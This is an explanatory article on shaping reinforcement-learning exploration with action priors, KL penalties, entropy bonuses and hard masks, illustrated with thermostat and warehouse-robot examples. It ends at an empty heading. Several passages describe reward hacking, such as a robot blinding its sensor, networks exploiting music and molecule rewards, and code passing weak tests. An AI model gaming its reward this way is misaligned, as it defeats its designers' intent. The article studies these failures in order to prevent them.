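# Shaping what a reinforcement-learning agent explores: action priors, general exploration and hard limits on states

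## What exploration is, and three ways to shape it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train legged robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. Exploration means trying actions that do not look best given what the agent knows so far, because their outcomes may teach it something.

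In the simplest setting, the agent's only data comes from its own actions, so steering its exploration also steers what it ends up doing. Designers can give the agent a distribution over actions that encodes desired behaviour and penalise it for deviating from that distribution. They can also reward variety or novelty without favouring any particular behaviour, or rule out certain states and actions altogether.

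### States, actions and return

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The thermostat has two actions, heater on and heater off, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A sensible policy switches the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. At the start of training, the policy is closer to random, and the temperature swings wildly. The agent doesn't control how fast the room warms or cools, but those physics and the policy together determine which temperatures occur.

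The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the room starts cold, needs three steps of heating to come within range, and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …, or 7.29. A policy that needs five steps gets a return of about 5.90. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets discounting as assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. Since policies and surroundings can both be random, algorithms maximise the expected return, J(π).

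### Why an agent learns only about what it tries

Many algorithms estimate how good each action is in each state and revise the estimates as rewards come in. Suppose the thermostat keeps these estimates in a table, all starting at zero, and follows a greedy rule that picks the action with the highest estimate and leaves the heater off in a tie. In a room at 65°F, the heater stays off, the room cools, the reward is 0, and the estimate does not change. This repeats at every step, so the thermostat never learns what turning the heater on would do, even though the reward function is good. A neural network in place of the table would produce an estimate for the untried action, but only by extrapolating, with no experience of that action.

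The simplest solution is for the agent to sometimes choose an action other than the one with the highest estimate. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Boltzmann exploration instead makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(estimate/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Murphy compares the two on a small problem with two actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. When the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, the Boltzmann rule picks the action with the lower estimate 45% of the time. This falls to 12% when the estimates are 4 and 6, and to practically zero when they are 1 and 9. The ε-greedy rule picks that action 5% of the time in all three cases. Under both rules, the agent gives up some reward now for information that may bring more reward later, which researchers call the exploration-exploitation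 tradeoff.

A thermostat that explores may leave a room chilly, but other agents can do much more harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. An ε-greedy rule chooses its random actions without regard to which ones are dangerous, even though the danger is often easy to predict. The paper points out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or buy a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Much of the work on shaping exploration aims to give the agent this kind of knowledge before it acts.

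### Entropy, KL divergence and occupancy measure

Three quantities recur in this work. Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A thermostat that chooses "on" or "off" with equal probability has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. One that chooses "on" with probability 0.9 has about 0.33 nats, and one that always chooses "on" has zero.

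KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another. Its main use here is to compare a policy with an action prior, π0: a fixed or learned distribution over actions towards which training pulls the agent. The literature also calls it a reference policy, a base policy or a behaviour prior. The divergence of the policy from the prior is

KL(π||π0) = Σₐ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s) / π0(a|s)]

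Say an engineer who knows that cold rooms need heat gives the thermostat a prior of (0.9, 0.1) over "on" and "off" at 65°F, while the untrained policy is still at (0.5, 0.5). Then

KL(π||π0) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51 nats

KL(π0||π) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 ≈ 0.37 nats

The two directions give different values because each log ratio is weighted by its probability under the first distribution. The log ratio for "off" is large because the coin-tossing policy leaves the heater off half the time and the prior makes that choice rare. Its weight is one half when the policy comes first and one tenth when the prior does.

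KL(π||π0) is infinite if the policy ever takes an action to which the prior gives zero probability. It stays finite if the policy specialises by dropping an action that the prior allows. For example, a thermostat that always heats at 65°F is only about 0.11 nats from the prior above. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that this direction of the KL divergence favours policies that stay within the prior's support, the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability.

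An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, is equivalent up to a constant to a penalty for departing from a uniform action prior. For a uniform prior over K actions, KL(π||π0) equals ln K − H(π). In the second calculation, this is 0.69 minus 0.33, or 0.37 nats before the terms are rounded. The first two ways of shaping exploration therefore overlap formally, and differ only in whether the prior favours some actions over others.

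Both quantities describe choices in one state at a time, and neither records which states the agent reaches. That is the job of the occupancy measure, the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits over time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) E_π[Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}]

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it does not. The thermostat that needs three steps to warm its room, with γ = 0.9, has 0.271 of its occupancy at temperatures out of range and 0.729 within range. Multiply each pair's occupancy by its reward, add up, and the result is the return, scaled by 1 − γ: here 0.729, a tenth of the 7.29 above. A policy's return therefore depends on nothing but its occupancy measure and the reward function. The agent's own experience, likewise, comes only from pairs to which the policies it has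 run give some occupancy.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

So far we have taken the reward as given. In practice, someone has to write it down or fit it to data, and the agent usually ends up training on a proxy for the true reward, which is what its designers want. Reward hacking happens when the agent raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. For example, Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess in an office. It could earn that reward by switching off its vision.

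In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that can clean any of three rooms and whose true reward is 1 per clean room. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2), even though this leaves fewer rooms clean. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen, no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. They call a proxy unhackable when no increase in its expected return can lower the true expected return. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. For any finite set of policies, however, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist. Whether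 a proxy is safe to optimise therefore depends on which policies the agent can reach, which exploration directly affects.

A standard that nearly every proxy fails is of limited use to an engineer. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a looser one, which starts from how people choose proxies: they picture some ordinary range of behaviour and pick a reward that makes sense there. In a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, the true reward might be a short total commute, and average speed is a reasonable proxy, since under normal driving the two go together. Formally, the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the state-action pairs that an action prior visits. Hacking has occurred if the policy trained on the proxy then earns less true reward than the prior did:

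J(π, R_true) < J(π0, R_true)

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. The definition is useful because it identifies where the problem arises, in regions that the prior rarely or never visits and where the correlation isn't guaranteed to hold. But it also judges a policy against the prior, so if the prior is poor, a policy can meet the standard and still fall far short of what the designers hoped for.

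### How a language model fits the scheme

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and appending that token to the text as the transition. An episode starts with the user's prompt and stops when the model emits an end marker. The policy starts as the base model, which has already learned from a great deal of text, rather than as a random policy, and exploration consists largely of sampling different answers from it. Many treatments instead regard the whole answer as a single action. Both views give the same KL divergence, because the divergence between distributions over whole answers is the expected sum of the token-by-token divergences.

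The reward normally arrives at the end, from either a learned reward model or a program that checks the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they train the language model to score well with the reward model, which is inherently a proxy for what people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checking program instead. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, introduced the name, and its checker gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual questions with a database to consult, and games as domains where such checks are possible.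 A checker avoids the reward model's errors, but it can still be a proxy, because incorrect code that passes a weak set of tests gets the full reward.

### Three approaches and two goals

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already outlined the three approaches. It mentions limiting how far the agent may deviate from a baseline policy learned from demonstrations, exploring randomly or optimistically as standard algorithms do, and letting the agent explore freely within a region that designers know to be safe.

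An action prior penalises departures from chosen behaviour. Training subtracts a penalty of β for every nat of KL(π||π0), the divergence of the agent's policy π from the prior π0, so the agent mostly explores actions the prior already makes likely. Tirumala and colleagues use the prior both to guide the search and to constrain the final solution. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, as long as the action lies within the prior's support.

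General exploration does not favour any particular behaviour. An entropy bonus keeps the policy random. A novelty bonus adds reward for actions the agent has seldom tried in a given state, and coverage methods are designed to spread the occupancy measure over as many states as possible. The task reward determines which behaviours the agent keeps.

Hard limits forbid certain states or actions regardless of the reward, typically through a mask over the available actions or a shield that overrides the policy. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot helicopter that drops its learned policy and climbs whenever it gets too near the ground. High in the air, it can explore freely because there is time to rescue it. Hard limits do not determine how the agent explores within them, so designers can combine them with either of the other approaches.

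We can compare the three approaches on two goals. The first is control over what the agent learns, meaning whether the finished policy does what its designers wanted and not merely what the proxy rewarded. The second is safety, both during and after training. An approach can achieve one without the other. A walking robot that trains in simulation can fall a million times without harm, so only the finished policy matters. A helicopter that learns in the air has to avoid crashing while it trains, and even if it never crashes, it may still learn to hack its reward.

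## The case for an action prior

Few people could write a reward function for a pleasant melody or considerate driving, but many could supply examples or estimate how often a sensible agent would choose each action. An action prior brings that knowledge into training. Its supporters argue that it can capture preferences the reward leaves out, discourage an action without banning it, and save the agent a lot of fruitless trial and error.

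### The objective and its optimum

Take a single decision in which each action a earns a reward r(a). Training with an action prior maximises the expected reward minus the penalty:

J_β(π) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π||π0)

To find the best policy, write the reward as β ln exp(r(a)/β) and spell out the KL divergence. Both terms then fit into one sum:

J_β(π) = −β Σₐ π(a) ln [π(a) / (π0(a) exp(r(a)/β))]

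This would be a KL divergence, multiplied by −β, if the terms π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) added up to 1. In general they add up to some other number, Z. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper distribution,

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J_β(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π||π*)

The policy does not affect β ln Z, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*, the prior reweighted by the exponential of the reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and also shows that if the agent cannot represent π* exactly, maximising the objective means getting as close to π* as it can, as measured by KL(π||π*). *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) stresses that the result follows from the objective itself and not from the algorithm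 used to train the language model, such as PPO, GRPO or DPO.

### A robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction in a warehouse. It can turn left along a marked lane, take a shortcut across a floor where people are working, or wait. The proxy reward measures only speed, giving 1 for left, 2 for the shortcut and 0 for waiting. The designers want the robot to keep to the lane and almost never cross the work floor, so they choose a prior of 0.90 for left, 0.01 for the shortcut and 0.09 for waiting.

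With β = 1, the weights π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) are

left: 0.90 × e¹ ≈ 2.446

shortcut: 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074

wait: 0.09 × e⁰ = 0.090

They add up to Z ≈ 2.610, and dividing by Z gives the shortcut a probability of about 2.8%. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.03, for a score of 0.96. A robot that always took the shortcut would get a reward of 2 but a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.61, for a score of −2.61.

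The table compares this policy with what happens under other priors and penalty weights.

| Prior and penalty weight | Left | Shortcut | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' prior, β = 1 | 93.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Uniform prior, β = 1 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| Designers' prior with the shortcut masked, β = 1 | 96.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Designers' prior, β ≈ 0.22 | 50.0% | 50.0% | under 0.1% |
| Designers' prior, β = 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.6% | under 0.1% |

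At β = 0.1, the robot crosses the work floor almost every time, although the prior has not changed. The reason is clearest from the odds between two actions:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π0(a) / π0(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

The prior makes left 90 times as likely as the shortcut, so the two actions become equally likely only if the shortcut's reward is higher by β ln 90, or about 4.5β. Its reward is higher by 1, so the shortcut becomes the more likely action once β falls below about 0.22.

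Only the ratio of reward to β matters here, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Designers therefore can't tell how strongly a prior will restrain the agent without knowing how large the proxy reward can get. If the robot found a way to earn 10 from the shortcut, β = 1 would no longer restrain it.

### Entropy bonuses and masks as special cases

Splitting the KL divergence into two parts shows how an action prior relates to the other approaches:

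J_β(π) = Σₐ π(a) [r(a) + β ln π0(a)] + β H(π)

A KL penalty thus has the same effect as an entropy bonus plus β ln π0(a) added to each action's reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, therefore assumes a uniform prior without losing generality, since the reward can include the effect of any other prior. At the junction with β = 1, the adjusted rewards are about 0.89 for left, −2.61 for the shortcut and −2.41 for waiting. With β = 0.1, they are 0.99, 1.54 and −0.24, so the shortcut has the highest adjusted reward.

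A uniform prior leaves only the entropy bonus, so the robot takes the shortcut two times in three. The bonus keeps it trying every action, but only the proxy reward makes it favour some actions over others. A prior probability of zero makes the adjustment minus infinity, which is equivalent to masking the action. The designers' prior lies between these two extremes.

The policy that training finds can also differ from the optimal one. Suppose the designers cut the shortcut's prior probability to one in a million and set β = 0.05. The optimal policy would still take the shortcut 99.8% of the time. But a robot that begins by sampling from the prior has a 99% chance of never trying the shortcut in its first 10,000 visits to the junction, and until it does, it can't learn the shortcut's reward. A very small prior probability can therefore act like a ban during training, but without a ban's guarantees.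 If the robot tries the shortcut even once, or training runs for longer, the reward can outweigh the prior.

### From one decision to many

When decisions follow one another, an action also matters for where it leads. Tirumala and colleagues charge the penalty at every step and discount it along with the rewards. They fix β at 1; with β written in, the objective is

E_π[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) − β KL(π(·|sₜ)||π0(·|sₜ)))]

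The optimum keeps its form, but a quantity that takes account of the future replaces the immediate reward. The soft Q function, Q(s,a), is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, net of later penalties. The soft V function, V(s), is the value of being in state s, net of the penalty there as well:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β ln Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

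π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/β)

Here s′ is the next state. In a task with a fixed end, one can compute V by working backwards from the last step. V is "soft" because it lies between the average Q under the prior and the highest Q among the actions the prior allows, which at the junction are 0.92 and 2. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks.

Through these values, the prior also affects earlier decisions. Suppose the robot is one step away from the junction, going there earns no reward, γ is 0.9 and β is 1. Going to the junction is then worth about 0.86 under the designers' prior and 1.18 under a uniform one, so another route worth 1 would be the better choice only under the designers' prior. The prior thus makes the robot less likely to approach places where the reward comes mainly from actions that the designers discourage.

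### From control theory to language models

The mathematics comes from control theory, where the prior originally described how a system behaves without steering. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), Kappen studied noisy systems that move continuously. The equation for steering them with the smallest total penalty is normally non-linear and very hard to solve in high dimensions. Kappen showed that a logarithmic transformation makes it linear if steering is penalised less in noisy directions than in quiet ones. One can then estimate the solution by simulating unsteered paths and giving more weight to those with a smaller total penalty.

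Kappen also ran into the problem of rare events. In one example, a drifting particle must pass through one of two gaps in a wall, and hitting the wall has infinite cost. Most unsteered paths hit the wall, so even 100,000 of them gave cost estimates off by as much as 6 for some starting points. Simulating paths around good routes found in advance cut the largest error to about 0.1, with only 100 paths per starting point.

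Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) developed the idea for systems that jump between discrete states. The controller can change the probability of each jump, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities. A jump whose uncontrolled probability is zero stays impossible, which in this setting reflects the physics of the system. Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) illustrates the tradeoff with a fair coin that incurs a cost of 1 whenever it lands heads. Biasing the coin so that it never lands heads would cost ln 2, or about 0.69, which is more than the average cost of 0.5 from leaving it alone. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27, for a total cost of about 0.38.

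The main attraction at the time was speed, because the formula for the optimum removes the need to search over actions. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method found shortest paths about five times as fast as standard dynamic programming. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) then applied the KL cost to whole trajectories, called the resulting problems "KL control problems", and showed that Kappen's earlier method was a special case. Roboticists adopted Kappen's method, and *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces its spread through robot learning to controllers that replan as they go.

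*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used a prior that described the melodies people tend to write, rather than the behavior of an unsteered physical system. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs and used its predictions as the prior. They then trained a copy of the network with rewards for following rules of music theory. If the copy moved away from the prior, it would lose some of the useful information the network had learned from the songs. Dymetman credits Ziegler and colleagues with adopting the objective for fine-tuning language models in 2019, and it became a standard part of RLHF.

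*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula to train language-model agents but sets π0 to the recent version of the policy that generated the training data. This moving prior limits the size of each update but, as Tirumala and colleagues observe of such methods, does not necessarily constrain where the policy ends up. Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

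### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of the evidence to get an updated belief, the posterior. Levine makes the connection exact by adding a yes-or-no event at each step, "this action was optimal", with probability exp(r). A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. At the junction, subtracting 2 from each reward meets this condition without changing π*. With β = 1, the probability of "optimal" is then about 0.37 for left, 1 for the shortcut and 0.14 for waiting. Multiplying these by the prior gives 0.331, 0.010 and 0.012. The shortcut's share of the total is 2.8%, as before.

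Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply this reading to language models. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Training is a form of variational inference, which means fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior too complicated to compute directly. The penalty weight determines how much the evidence counts. In work on AI safety, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes up the same idea and notes that a strong penalty produces a modest update. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's entire trajectory.

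Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit as letting designers separate the choice of a target distribution from the problem of reaching it. Either can fail without the other. When the robot at β = 0.1 crosses the work floor 99.6% of the time, training has worked but the target is wrong. When a robot never samples a valuable action because its prior probability is one in a million, the target may be fine but the search has failed. Better algorithms would solve only the search problem, and with a wrong target they would produce the bad policy sooner.

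The same view also covers bans. For a chatbot that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues suggest multiplying the base model's probability for each text by 0 if it contains a swear word and by 1 otherwise. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted texts. Developers could train a model to approximate the resulting distribution, or reach it without training by discarding answers that contain swear words and sampling again.

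The analogy can mislead when actions have uncertain outcomes. Exact Bayesian updating on "everything went optimally" also makes lucky outcomes seem more likely. Levine shows that it replaces the expected value of the next state, E[V(s′)], with ln E[exp V(s′)], which the best outcome can dominate. For example, a gamble with a 10% chance of a state worth 10 and a 90% chance of one worth −10 has an expected value of −8, but its value under this formula is 7.7. An agent that planned this way would take very bad risks. Variational inference avoids this by keeping the outcome probabilities fixed and adjusting only the policy, which gives the soft Q function above.

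Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. It also does not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

### What a prior can add to a reward

The most distinctive argument for a prior is that it supplies what the reward leaves out. Jaques and colleagues note that good rewards are hard to design and that designers often can't fully trust the ones they write by hand. They deliberately left their music rules incomplete and expected the prior to provide the rest. With β = 0.5, the share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63.3% in the original network to almost zero, and the share in a recognisable motif rose from 5.9% to about 75% in the two best versions. In 192 pairwise ratings, listeners clearly preferred the tuned melodies to the original network's.

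The ratings did not include a network trained on the rules without the prior, so they don't show that the prior made the music more pleasant. The better evidence for the prior is that the network without it drifted far from the music it had learned from, while all the versions with a prior stayed closer. The original network gave the drifted network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what notes chosen at random from the 38 options would get.

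A second experiment with molecules shows that a prior gives little protection against an exploit whose steps are already likely under it. Jaques and colleagues rewarded a network for chemical formulas that were valid and resembled drugs. They had to add penalties after finding that the network could exploit the reward by repeating a trivial one-atom molecule or by writing long chains of carbon. Even then, it favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules, partly because carbon was already very likely under the prior. One measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

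Korbak and colleagues argue that a prior would be worth having even with a perfect reward. Without a penalty for departing from the prior, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, and a model that always produced the single best story would be a poor storyteller. In their view, this collapse is a flaw in the objective, separate from poor exploration and reward hacking. They cite fine-tuning methods that achieve comparable results by matching a target distribution instead of maximising reward.

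A prior also determines how the agent chooses between actions with equal reward, which matters in RLVR because many answers can pass the checker. Suppose a checker gave the robot 1 for either left or the shortcut and 0 for waiting. Without a penalty, every mixture of left and shortcut would be equally good. With even a tiny penalty, the optimum is close to the prior restricted to successful actions, which is 98.9% left and 1.1% shortcut. Dymetman proves this limit for any pass-or-fail reward, but warns that real networks may not reach it. When a network can't represent the ideal mixture, lowering β tends to push it towards a few correct answers.

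### Grading actions and shrinking the search

An action prior can discourage an action without forbidding it, so the agent can still make exceptions. Suppose something blocks the marked lane, and turning left now earns −5. With β = 1, the robot under the designers' prior takes the shortcut 43% of the time and mostly waits otherwise. A robot with the shortcut masked would wait 94% of the time, however urgent the delivery. If the designers discouraged the shortcut only because crossing the floor annoys people, an occasional crossing may be worth it. If crossing could injure someone, they would want the mask, because the robot makes exceptions based on the proxy reward, which doesn't account for injuries.

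Anchoring to a prior can also make training more predictable. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) studied how much an agent's behaviour varies when it is trained several times from different random starting points. They raised β wherever two value estimates within a run disagreed. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this cut the divergence between separately trained policies by up to two orders of magnitude, while performance stayed competitive. Learning was somewhat slower, and raising β everywhere could harm it. Their prior was uniform, favouring no action over another, so the benefit came from pulling every run towards the same policy.

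The remaining argument, from Tirumala and colleagues, is that an informative prior makes learning easier because it restricts the trajectories the agent has to search. The effect compounds with every step. If the robot has to pass ten junctions like the first and earns a reward only for turning left at all of them, a robot that chooses at random would succeed about once in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, trips. One that samples from the designers' prior would succeed on 35% of them. But if the only rewarded route took the shortcut every time, the random robot would do just as well as before, while the robot with the prior would succeed once in 10²⁰ trips. Tirumala and colleagues therefore want a prior that is general enough to include the solutions to many tasks but narrow enough to make the search manageable.

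## Where action priors come from and how agents explore with them

The designers of the warehouse robot could write its prior by hand because the robot had three actions in a single state. Most agents face more states and actions than anyone could list, so developers usually learn the prior from solved tasks, demonstrations or a large pretrained model. They also have to decide how the agent will use it. The same prior can limit how often the agent takes an action, penalize that action, or affect only the data the agent collects.

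### Priors written by hand

A designer who can't solve a task can often rule out some bad moves. In a maze, for example, it is much easier to write a prior that avoids walls and visible dead ends than one that finds the exit (Centa and Preux, 2022, *Soft Action Priors*). A prior can be useful in some states and misleading in others. One taken from a robot that opens doors, for instance, would also bias an exploring robot with no door in front of it.

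As the previous section showed, a KL penalty in effect adds a bonus of β ln π0(a|s) to the reward. Centa and Preux replace β with a weight ω(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent learns separately for each state based on how well the bonus accounts for errors in its value estimates. They tested this on a thousand small grid worlds. In each, they trained an expert to serve as the prior, then corrupted it by substituting a policy that favours the worst actions, either at random steps or in selected states. The adaptive method matched existing ones when the expert was intact and beat them when it was corrupted, by a wider margin when the corruption was worse.

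A learned weight has a drawback when the prior is meant to correct for a flawed reward, because the agent learns the weight from that same reward. At the warehouse junction, a prior that keeps the robot off the work floor lowers the reward for speed, so the weight could fall towards zero in the state where the designers most wanted the prior to affect the robot's actions.

### Priors distilled from solved tasks

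If an agent has already solved several related tasks, its policies contain knowledge that could help with the next one. Tirumala and colleagues work out which single prior would serve all the tasks best. Task w has the policy π_w, and the prior does not know which task the agent is doing. It knows only the history x of states and actions so far, which may make some tasks more likely than others. The best prior minimises the expected divergence

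Σ_w p(w|x) KL(π_w||π0)

Only one part of this sum depends on the prior:

−Σₐ [Σ_w p(w|x) π_w(a|x)] ln π0(a|x)

It is smallest when π0 equals the distribution in square brackets, so

π0*(a|x) = Σ_w p(w|x) π_w(a|x)

The best shared prior is thus a mixture of the task policies, each weighted by the posterior probability of its task given the history.

Suppose the warehouse robot passes a second junction on trips to both the loading dock and the packing tables. Its dock policy turns left there 90% of the time, and its packing policy turns right equally often. If the route so far makes a dock trip 80% likely, the best prior turns left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The divergence from this prior is about 0.08 nats on a dock trip and 0.92 nats on a packing trip, so the penalty is larger when the robot does something unusual for its situation.

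In *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics*, Biza, Wang and colleagues (2021) take the maximum of the task policies instead of their average, then rescale it to sum to 1. At the second junction, left and right would each get 0.5, because each is the usual choice for one of the tasks. Averaging gives the actions needed for rare tasks a low probability, and taking the maximum raises it, which helps exploration. A policy can be unreliable in states it wasn't trained on, so the team also trains a classifier to predict which tasks lead to a given state, and leaves out the policies for the other tasks.

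Both methods pass on whatever habits the earlier policies had. If those policies learned to hack their rewards, the prior will make the same exploits more likely on the next task.

### Hiding the goal from the prior

If the prior received the same input as the policy, the best prior would be a copy of the policy, and the penalty would disappear. Tirumala and colleagues therefore give the prior only part of the policy's input, which is called information asymmetry. For example, a prior that receives a robot's joint positions and speeds but not its destination can learn how to walk but not where to go. Walking is useful for any destination, so the prior transfers to new ones.

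The penalty then discourages the agent from using information hidden from the prior. Tirumala and colleagues show that the expected KL divergence is an upper bound on the conditional mutual information between the action and the hidden input, which measures how strongly the action depends on that input. In one of their experiments, a simulated humanoid follows a moving target whose location the prior does not receive. The divergence stays low while the humanoid walks and spikes when a new target appears and the humanoid has to turn.

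How much information to hide from the prior depends on the task. In another experiment, a simulated ant with eight joints had to push a box to one location and then walk to another. It earned 10 for each part and another 50 for completing both. Many agents learned the easier walking part and never discovered the reward for moving the box. Agents learned fastest when the prior received information about the ant's body and the box but not the target locations. When Tirumala and colleagues sampled actions from this prior, the ant pushed the box around, whereas a prior that received only information about the body made it wander. On three other tasks, training with a prior always helped, and priors with partial information beat those with full information. These comparisons use the best configuration found for each method, averaged over five runs, so they don't show how much tuning each prior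 needs.

### Priors from demonstrations and pretrained models

When people or other controllers have already performed similar tasks, developers can train a model to predict the actions they took, which is called behavioural cloning, and use the model as the prior. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, trained one robot policy on 10 human demonstrations and another on a dataset of over 60,000. A cloned prior can capture people's unwritten preferences, but it can fail in states its data doesn't cover.

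In *SFP*, Bagatella, Christen and Hilliges (2022) give the prior even less information than Tirumala and colleagues do. Their "state-free" prior receives only the agent's past actions, and in most experiments only the latest one. They trained it on 4,000 recordings of simple behaviour, such as a robot arm reaching for random points. The prior can learn that purposeful movement tends to continue in the same direction, but it can't learn where to reach because it has no information about the surroundings.

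In RLHF, the prior is the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. Roboticists have started to use pretrained models in a similar way. Wagenmaker and colleagues also worked with a generalist robot policy of 3.3 billion parameters that follows instructions in ordinary language. It is built on a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. (The robot policy happens to be called π0, the same symbol used here for any action prior.)

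### Putting the prior in the objective

The most direct way to use a prior is the KL penalty. Tirumala and colleagues usually train the policy and the prior together. The agent acts and stores its experience, then uses samples of it to update its value estimates, subtracting the penalty from the value of later states. Next, it adjusts the policy to increase the estimated value minus the penalty, with an entropy bonus to encourage variety. Finally, it moves the prior closer to the policy, using only the information the prior is allowed to have. Over repeated cycles, behavior that works for one goal starts to guide exploration for others. For a new task, the researchers freeze the prior and train a new policy against it.

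The kind of network used for the prior affects which behaviors it can capture. In a navigation experiment by Tirumala and colleagues, an agent had to visit targets in sequences, some much more common than others. A prior with memory learned the common sequences, while one without memory learned only to move between targets. The researchers then set a new task that rewarded one of the more common sequences. Before any training on it, sampling actions from the prior with memory earned an average return of 82, compared with 34 for the prior without memory.

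A prior that is too simple may give the highest probability to an action that is never right. Suppose an agent should choose −1 if a light is on and +1 if it is off, but the prior doesn't take the light as an input. A prior shaped like a single bell curve has to cover both actions, so 0 is its most likely action. Tirumala and colleagues address this with a two-level prior, in which the upper level samples an abstract action and the lower level turns it into movements. On a box-pushing task, the average divergence between policy and prior was 2.64 with a two-level prior and 11.35 with a simple one.

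Transfer can also slow learning or lead to worse final performance. On a task that required bringing two boxes together, the simple priors slowed learning. Some of them had been learned poorly in the earlier training, and results improved when the researchers discarded these. In another test, an ant had to jump over gaps of different widths. Agents that reused the lower level of the prior unchanged ended up performing worse than agents that learned their own lower level. The penalty kept this new lower level close to the prior, but it could still learn to jump the wider gaps.

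### Drawing exploratory actions from the prior

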